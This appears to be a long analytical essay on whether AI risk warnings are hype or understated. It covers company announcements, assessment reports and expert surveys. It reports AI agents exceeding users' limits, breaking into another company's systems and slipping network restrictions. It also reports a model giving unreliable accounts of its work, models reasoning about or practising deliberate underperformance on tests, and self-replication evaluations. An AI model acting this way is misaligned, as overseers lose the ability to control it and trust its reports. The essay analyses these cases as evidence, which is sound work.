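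Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that "many of us know about these systems". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre had also shared drafts and unpublished findings with Claude while using it for his research. If that material had reached the model, Claude would have been recalling an answer rather than finding one. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Claude had used Mestre's work.

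Mestre finds it more plausible that people supplied more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from but did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and other experts in the field. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw "a real shift", because the agents had judged for themselves what was interesting in the data.

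The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's next biological result. In November it reported that Claude had helped find bacterial and viral relatives of vaults, hollow protein particles in animal cells whose purpose is unknown. The team took the laboratory work further this time, and seven of the fifteen proteins it purified assembled into vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found the work exciting but could not say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

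Something real happened in each of these cases, and any exaggeration was about how much of it was due to the AI. Investors pay for the AI's contribution, which is also the part outsiders can least easily verify. Reporters pick out disputed announcements, so we can't infer from these cases how often companies exaggerate. But the cases do suggest how hype about AI's abilities can unintentionally turn into hype about its dangers. Someone who believes that AI already does biology unaided will also expect it to help a would-be poisoner more than it can.

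### The argument that danger sells

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, thinks some of the alarm about AI is deliberate, and he lists what people gain from it in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Fear brings cheap publicity. It can attract investors, since a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot", and it lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to reckless competitors. Entrepreneurs who sell compliance services profit when lawmakers impose new requirements, and Ng alleges that a prominent backer of California's SB 1047 had this kind of conflict of interest.

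He also accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including those who release models for anyone to download. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry shaping regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI could easily afford a safety audit that costs a few million dollars, but the expense could put a small rival out of business. A large company might therefore welcome the audit and use talk of extinction to get it.

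In 2023, AI executives and scientists signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The law professor Ryan Calo responded in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that a business that hears such a warning mainly fears being left behind, and a government fears losing to China. He added that companies can address a remote threat cheaply, with white papers, workshops and donations, while fixing biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs would cost them a lot of money. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, and he counted some as mentors and friends.

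Critics of AI can also end up advertising it. *The postman always rings twice*, by Horning, explains that Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes developers' extravagant claims at face value. For example, a campaigner who warns that chatbots will soon control how whole nations vote has accepted a sales pitch about their persuasive power, but presents that power as a danger. Vice applied the idea to AI doom in a podcast with Vinsel and admitted that its own technology desk was fond of the genre. But the label fits only if the developers' claims are in fact extravagant, so it can't be used as evidence that they are. After the Astra result, a critic who takes rapid progress seriously is not simply repeating advertising.

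If the capture argument is right, we would expect AI companies to keep asking for rules their rivals can't meet. Sam Altman's call for licensing in 2023 fits that prediction. But in the same year he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome, and by 2025 he had turned against licensing in the United States. That record looks more like an ordinary company's preference for light regulation than a lasting plan to keep out competitors.

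People outside the companies also have interests. A non-profit founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it concluded that the danger was small. Academics can win grants by studying extinction risk or make a name by debunking it, and Calo expected donations to flow to computer science departments willing to discuss AI in those terms. Groups that campaign on AI's present harms compete with extinction campaigners for attention. Journalists can benefit from publishing a startling claim and again from exposing it, as The Next Web did with Astra. These rewards are real, but the critics only infer that they influence what people say. Ng comes closest to offering evidence, reporting that he has seen people become more alarmist after mild statements brought them praise or attention.

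### What danger costs a company

Anthropic's filing for its share sale devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section has more than four times as many words as Meta's did, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length alone proves little about the company's sincerity, because the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and the share-sale specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that sprawling lists are common. But Anthropic also presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers it describes, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is very close to the saviour's pitch that Ng had complained about.

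The same pages contain reasons a company might prefer that nobody talked about danger. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also expects that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and stricter regulation for all of them. A public warning may also hurt the company in court, because an injured party can cite it as proof that the company foresaw the harm.

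Precautions against danger can reduce sales more directly. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model was too risky to make public because it outperformed humans at some hacking tasks. Sceptics regard such statements as advertising. Anthropic later released a version of that model, Claude Fable 5, and promoted it for drug discovery. But Fable 5's safeguards passed some biology and chemistry questions to an older, presumably weaker model, and AI researchers immediately objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The claim of danger may have made the model more appealing, but the safeguards made it worse for some of the scientists Anthropic hoped to attract.

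Companies play down danger when they have something to sell. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. It reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of the trials of a new test, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Scripps News suggests that biological discoveries give executives a happier story to set against the "doomsaying" about their products. Executives would have little need for such a story if predictions of doom reliably increased sales. The most convenient message for an AI company is probably that today's model is safe and tomorrow's will be very powerful. Many worried researchers believe roughly that, and it may be true, but it is also the version of their belief that least harms current sales.

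### The model OpenAI didn't release

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave unreliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which called the decision a rare case of a major developer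 withholding a model on safety grounds.

This decision is hard to explain if safety talk is only publicity. OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a more capable product, and the faults it announced were unflattering. An investor might be impressed to hear that a model is too powerful to release, but a model that misreports its own work has a quality problem. Still, OpenAI didn't need any unusual concern for humanity to make this choice. Ordinary commercial prudence could have led to it, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

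The pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier is somewhat better evidence. After an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, the company stopped the affected training run and suspended training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models. Withdrawing a product protects customers, but halting training also delays future products while rivals keep working. Fear of lawsuits and regulators could still explain the pause. At the least, OpenAI considered the danger from its present agents serious enough to accept that delay, which is hard to reconcile with a purely invented threat, though the pause is almost no evidence of whether its leaders expect extinction.

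### Sincerity, motive and truth

A warning is more likely to be sincere if it hurts the speaker's own product but not competitors' products. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 fits that description fairly well, but a statement that all future AI may be lethal does not, because it applies equally to every rival and doesn't hurt this year's sales. If the warnings were marketing, executives should also sound more alarmed to customers and investors than to colleagues. Jacob Coxon reported the reverse, and if he was right, the executives he described were not inventing their fear for publicity. People with no AI product to sell, such as Nate Soares, have issued the gravest warnings, so the companies' marketing can't be the only source of the alarm.

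Researchers could also test the marketing theory by comparing the timing of executives' statements about danger with the dates of funding rounds, product launches and hearings on new laws. If the warnings grew stronger before each funding round and weaker whenever a binding rule came close, the theory would be much more credible. Altman's change of tone between 2023 and 2025 is suggestive, but it is a single case.

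Published estimates of AI risk could be too high even if every expert is sincere. The people who, in Ng's account, grow more alarmist with each round of praise may believe what they say. A company founded by worried people will also tend to hire worried people, and reporters will quote the most quotable of them. The pressures towards silence could also bias estimates the other way, by making honest experts sound too calm.

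A motive to say something weakens the speaker's word as evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. OpenAI had a strong motive to boast about Astra, and Astra was much better than its predecessor. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 5 per cent and hears a warning from a person who would be twice as likely to give it if the danger were real. The listener should move to about 9.5 per cent. If the speaker would have given the warning for money whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 5 per cent. Neither case justifies going below 5 per cent, so people are wrong to treat an interested party's alarm as a reason to worry less.

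Ng accepts much of this. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. People could check OpenAI's claims about Astra against ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI's motives no longer mattered much. Nobody can test claims about extinction this way, so suspicion about motives lasts longer there. That suspicion should also apply to reassuring claims, since OpenAI had as much to gain from reporting that Astra never exceeded its authorised target as from reporting that it had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3.

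## How do the authors of AI risk assessments differ from climate assessors?

Brysse and colleagues attributed the caution of climate assessments partly to the way the IPCC writes them. Governments and accredited organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by those governments chooses the authors. Most authors work for universities or public research institutes, and the IPCC does not pay them. Over several years they review published research, most of it peer-reviewed, while outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to check that it agrees with the chapters it summarises.

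The loudest attacks on IPCC reports have come from people who think them alarmist. In 2010 critics seized on the 2007 report's mistaken statement that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The same report's low range for sea-level rise caused no comparable scandal. AI experts face attacks from both sides, with ITIF accusing them of alarmism and Nate Soares accusing them of timidity. Several kinds of institution produce AI risk assessments, and none works quite like the IPCC.

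### Who writes the text and who approves it

The closest counterpart to a climate assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Of the 33 writers listed under him, 18 give a university or research institute as their affiliation and none gives an AI developer. Most of the others work for think tanks and research groups, several of which exist to study the dangers of advanced AI.

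Governments have much less power over this text than over an IPCC summary. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the twenty-nine. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and about thirty civil-society organisations commented on a draft, and the writers accepted the comments they thought appropriate.

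No one has to endorse the AI report, which carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. Its writers therefore faced little of the pressure that consensus drafting puts on dramatic views, and they included the outliers. They report that some experts find human extinction plausible and that others think AI will never have the abilities needed to cause it. But they don't say how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell which views are common and which are rare.

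The chair's position could bias the text in the other direction. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, and one of the two bodies that staff its secretariat is Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The writers mention, as a possible remedy, AI systems that make predictions but do not act, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop such systems. But their description of present systems is restrained, and the senior advisers include prominent sceptics as well as Geoffrey Hinton. Among the sceptics are Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging inflated claims about AI, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey.

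The United Nations has a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members the following February. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that they come from companies and governments as well as universities and civil society. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

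The panel had three months to produce its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and met once in person and more than sixty times online. The panel describes the July text as a "broad consensus", which means that members don't have to endorse every point. This standard is looser than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but it still requires forty people from very different fields to accept the general picture.

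Bengio helped lead both projects, but the two reports treat loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues give it eight pages in the February report, including the possibility of extinction. The United Nations panel lists it beside bias, deception and flattery, in a document that also covers crop forecasts, neglected languages and AI toys. The panel's much broader mandate explains much of this difference. The General Assembly also barred the panel from military subjects, so it left out the military side of chemical and biological misuse. A reader who took the panel's report for a full account of the danger would underestimate it, even if no member feared sounding dramatic.

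The larger group was less restrained, however, in describing present systems. The panel wrote that deception by AI is "increasingly observed in practice". Bengio and colleagues had stressed that researchers saw only rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The panel was writing months later and in a hurry, either of which might explain the stronger wording. Its need for consensus did not reliably produce a milder text.

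### What the assessors can inspect

A climate scientist who distrusts one temperature record can check it against data from satellites, ocean buoys and weather stations that other people run. The most capable AI models, however, are kept on their developers' computers. According to the UN panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent assessment.

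Bengio and colleagues relied on other people's tests and drew on a wider range of documents than the IPCC usually does, including developers' reports and papers that had not been peer reviewed. They put an asterisk on every reference published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half its authors employed by one. This is a sensible warning, but some results may still have no independent measurement to check them against. The IPCC, by contrast, has never had to rely on oil companies for sea temperatures.

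Government institutes can do some of the measuring. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff also help to run the secretariat of the International Report, tested two models in 2025 on tasks an AI system would need to perform to copy itself onto new computers. Both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other tasks. In tests of this kind, models have also been unable to reliably pass the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. The institute's staff are civil servants, and their department promotes AI as well as testing it. In a foreword to the International Report, the responsible minister hoped that AI would "deliver prosperity for all". The staff have reason to avoid a needless scare, but they also have reason not to miss a real danger, because finding such dangers is the institute's main job.

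Independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, have no product to sell and don't answer to a government minister. For its best-known measurement, METR times skilled people on about 170 software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds a given share of the time. In the version Bengio and colleagues used, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take people a little over two hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of under half an hour. METR also ran the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent, so it has published findings that suit sceptics as well as people worried about AI risk. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

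AI assessors also face a problem that climate assessors don't, because some models can recognise a test. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 generated reasoning about whether to do badly on purpose so that the company would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Scores on tests for dangerous abilities can therefore be too low. Scores on ordinary benchmarks tend to be too high, because a model may have seen the questions in training and because the tests leave out much of what makes real work hard. Even an unbiased assessor could thus overstate how useful a model is and understate how dangerous it is.

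AI developers have the best access to their own models, but also the strongest interest in what the assessments conclude. Their employees write the system cards, and the company approves them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. The UN panel points out that developers also set the level of risk at which they restrict a model, with no outside verification.

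Yet these frameworks can reverse the burden of proof that the 95 per cent convention imposes, by treating a danger as real until there is good evidence that it isn't. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach deliberately leans towards alarm, so a decision to add safeguards is not a finding that the model is dangerous. The approach is also voluntary in most places, so a company under commercial pressure could choose an easier test next time.

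| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Institutes and evaluators | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authors' employers** | Mostly universities and public institutes | Universities, think tanks, research groups | Universities, companies, governments, civil society | A government or a non-profit | The developer |
| **Final say on the text** | Governments, for the summary | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus | The institute or evaluator | The developer |
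| **Main evidence** | Peer-reviewed research | Published research and company reports | Published research and company reports | Their own tests | The developer's own tests |
| **Access to the thing assessed** | Open measurements from many sources | Through other people's tests | Through other people's tests | Whatever developers grant | Full |

### Loss of control without a probability

The IPCC left ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level range, but the International Report does include loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They give no probability for it, calling the likelihood uncertain and the potential severity extreme.

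Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ so much because they combine several uncertain judgements. To cause a disaster by escaping human control, AI systems would need the ability to defeat that control, a tendency to use it that way, and a position in the world that gave them the opportunity. Suppose one expert gives each of these a 30 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. Multiplying the three gives a risk of about 3 per cent. An expert who puts each at 70 per cent gets about 34 per cent. The two disagree moderately about each step but more than tenfold about the outcome, and present-day experiments can narrow that gap only a little.

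The writers print other expert guesses, including forecasts of mathematics scores, of the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, and of the chance that AI progress will speed up sharply. They could also have printed the survey estimates of the chance of extinction, with warnings about who had answered.

The International Report gives no total comparable to the IPCC's sea-level range, so omitting a probability doesn't make any published figure too low. A minister comparing loss of control with online fraud, which has countable victims, may well give the unnumbered risk too little weight, while another may give it too much because the word "extinction" is frightening. Including a survey figure would not necessarily have made the report more accurate, because such figures depend strongly on who replies. The missing probability is a gap, but it is weak evidence that the writers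 were downplaying the danger.

### From plateau to acceleration

Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems still need a lot of human support. In the second, progress slows, and the AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, it continues at its recent pace, and they can do many computer-based tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates, and they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. The writers consider all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

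The top of this range is dramatic, but it stops at about the level of a very good human worker and doesn't include the far more capable systems that Soares fears. The larger weakness is that the scenarios have no probabilities. The IPCC's emission scenarios have none either, but those depend heavily on what governments decide. Whether AI training methods will hit a limit depends mostly on the technology, and forecasters can estimate how likely that is. The closest the report comes to such an estimate is a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years' worth of recent progress would soon happen in two. The median AI forecaster put it at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 8. Without more such estimates, nobody will be able to say that the range was too high or too low, because almost anything that happens by 2030 will fall inside it.

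The writers are more exact about software tasks, where the forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. They note that the length of task AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months, and infer that systems could handle tasks of several days by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel published a chart showing a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024. If the length starts at half an hour at the beginning of 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 58 hours after four years, or a week and a half of work. Doubling every 4.6 months would bring it to about 690 hours, or four months of work. The slower rate gives the milder forecast, but it also rests on more years of data, so a careful forecaster might have chosen it even without wanting to avoid a dramatic result.

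Delay is a simpler cause of understatement. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In July the UN panel reported a best score of 88 per cent. Anyone who relied on the February report that summer would have badly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics, though the writers had done nothing wrong. The climate changes little in the months between an IPCC author's last review of the evidence and publication. When a quantity is rising as fast as these scores, every printed assessment will be too low by the time people use it, unless the authors correct for the delay.

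### The people who warn

It made sense for Brysse and colleagues to look for one habit shared across a profession, because climate scientists mostly trained in similar departments and worked for similar employers, and they needed the respect of the same colleagues. The people who warn about AI have much less in common, and their circumstances are likely to lead them to make different errors.

Bengio and Hinton made their reputations by building the technology, long before they warned about it. A failed prediction of disaster would embarrass them but would not take away their prizes, so they can risk saying alarming things that a young lecturer can't. They are also famous enough that journalists will report even a tentative remark. Eminent scientists are therefore likely to hold back less than their colleagues, though this doesn't mean their estimates are too high.

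Researchers who depend on philanthropy often work in groups that attract donors and staff who are already worried about AI. This selection effect should be strongest in catastrophe estimates, because no result can contradict them, and weaker in work like METR's, because other people can repeat its measurements.

Company founders and their employees also face opposing pressures to sell and to keep quiet. An average of all these people's estimates would be hard to interpret. It could be close to the truth because their errors cancelled, but it would then shift whenever the mix of laureates, employees and campaigners changed.

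### Where least-drama bias is likely

The least-drama argument is strongest where a false alarm hurts the authors more than a false reassurance, where alarming claims need more proof than mild ones, and where a group has to agree on the wording. The IPCC fits all three conditions fairly well. Among the AI documents, the UN panel's reports are the most similar in procedure, because a large and varied group must agree on them. The pressure to understate risks could grow if governments start to argue over the reports. The first report shows only mixed signs of this bias.

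The International Report has a weaker form of the problem. Its writers hold laboratory evidence of dangerous behaviour to a scientific standard of proof, but they need nobody's approval and can report extreme views without adopting them. The report probably understates AI capabilities, mainly because of delay. It does not clearly understate or exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, because it gives no estimate of that risk.

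Government institutes and independent evaluators publish measurements, which depend less on the assessor's temperament, but their findings could understate dangerous abilities because evaluators have limited access and some models can detect tests. The climate argument applies least to system cards. Company employees write them and answer to their employer more than to a scientific community, and that employer profits from high scores and from assurances that the model is safe. The rule that a developer must act on a danger it cannot rule out pushes towards rating the danger higher, but only for the few dangers to which companies apply it.

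## How much does the answer depend on who counts as an expert?

Bengio and colleagues gave no probability that people will lose control of AI, so anyone who wants a number has to use surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose results differ more than a hundredfold. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent for extinction or something comparably bad. Surveys of AI researchers usually produce estimates of 5 or 10 per cent. Some of this variation is real disagreement about AI, but much of it depends on whom the organisers invited, what they asked and who replied.

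### Similar questions, different people

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. For the third round, in October 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (about 15 per cent) answered. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked one randomly chosen group about only the next hundred years, and their median was also 5 per cent. It asked another group about only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the general one.

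AI Impacts collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 per cent.

Although the median doubled in little more than a year, researchers had probably become only somewhat more worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording. In the fourth round the share was 51 per cent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3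 per cent.

The median also doesn't show how much these researchers disagree. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that non-experts can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

The Harvard figure comes from nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5 per cent for the audience before the event. The paper lists several possible reasons for the gap between the audience and the AI researchers. The audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, their question added the condition that AI development went "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. The audience was also self-selected, and people who give up their free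 time for an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already.

Specialists in AI risk also give high figures. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) describes a poll sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of whom 44 replied. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* compared the outcome with about fifteen earlier estimates and found it was roughly the fourth highest. As the commenter had expected, the institute's staff gave much higher numbers than everyone else.

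This pattern predates the current AI boom. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people with various claims to expertise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those who worked in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent.

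The lowest estimates come from a 2022 tournament in which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited superforecasters and specialists in several dangers, including AI. The median domain expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Even there, the organisers used the label "expert" loosely. AI Impacts notes that they invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, although he was not one. One such invitation does not discredit the panel, but the 3 per cent figure is the median among people who accepted invitations as experts, and a stricter definition could have raised or lowered it.

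### What the percentages measure

People most often misread these surveys by comparing AI Impacts' 5 per cent with a figure of 3 per cent from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), careless or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues say this corrects the emphasis on speculative, long-term dangers, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

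But AI Impacts' 5 per cent is the probability that a typical respondent gives to a disaster, while the 3 per cent is the share of people whose top concern is that disaster. Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity and is almost certain that faked videos will spoil the next election. Asked for her top concern, she might well name the videos. If every researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would find a median of 10 per cent and O'Donovan and colleagues would find that nobody worried most about extinction.

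In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 per cent thought so about very powerful AI with badly set goals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 10 per cent.

How the answers were sorted also matters a little. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about keeping AI under control and in line with human values in a separate category, which held 4 per cent of the answers. Some of these respondents may have meant a lasting loss of control, which AI Impacts would count with extinction. Even if all of them did, the total would be no more than 7 per cent. The London survey is therefore good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about from day to day, but almost no evidence about how likely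 they think it is.

AI Impacts' question is also ambiguous. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by its lead researcher Katja Grace, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent is literal extinction and how much is "disempowerment". Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone overstate what respondents said. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in 2023 and regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the questions never specified how extinction would happen, what the imagined AI could do, or when it could do it.

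The tournament used a much narrower event, in which fewer than 5,000 people survive, and a deadline of 2100. A world in which machines permanently control billions of living people would count for AI Impacts but not for the tournament. This difference must explain part of the gap between 5 per cent and the tournament's figures, but it doesn't explain the gap between the tournament's two groups, because they answered the same question.

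Estimates with different deadlines can also look more alike than they are. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, the headline figure in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), looks similar to the median of the fourth survey, but it covers only extinction within a decade. AI Impacts set no time limit and included disempowerment, so his estimate is far more alarming than the typical researcher's.

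The word "catastrophe" can have an even broader meaning. Late in 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing the group's. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

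These experts may not have been much more worried than the researchers in AI Impacts' sample, even though they gave higher numbers over only five years. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. The published figures are also means, which a few very worried people can raise. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median.

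If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15 per cent. The panel's estimates would then imply an 85 per cent chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030. Presumably the panel didn't mean that, because the categories overlap and one cyberattack could count under several of them. The percentages are more useful for ranking the risks than for judging how dangerous the next few years will be.

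The panel's membership probably mattered too. It included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk for banks and other large companies. Many of them deal with AI's dangers for a living, unlike most people who publish machine-learning papers.

| People asked | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 because of AI | Median about 0.4% |
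| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | The same | Median 10% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same, with AI "unimpeded" | Median about 50% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost by 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
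| Published AI researchers, 2024 (London survey) | None; they named their greatest worry | 3% named existential risk |

The largest effect of wording came from changing how people write a probability. Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in the usual way. If the result is right, many people who write "5 per cent" mean only "small, but not zero".

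AI Impacts fairly replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote 10, 25 or 50 per cent, and it would be odd if all of them really believed the chance was tiny. Those who had thought most about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare risks, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. AI Impacts also knows of no other case where so large an effect has been observed. The experiment is still worth repeating with AI researchers, since no other change of wording has nearly as large an effect.

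### Who chooses to study the danger

A selection effect is a distortion caused by who joins a group or answers a survey. People who fear AI have a strong reason to make a career of AI safety, while people who think the fear is silly have none. After some years, most specialists in AI risk will be worried people, whether or not the worry is justified. Their high estimates may therefore reflect the beliefs that led them into the field more than what they learned there.

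This makes it hard to interpret a finding in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and got 111 replies. The questionnaire tested whether they knew some basic ideas of AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, almost whatever their final goals are. Field writes that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in Field's table 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 37 per cent who knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most of these specialists did not know an argument that much of the case for extinction risk depends on.

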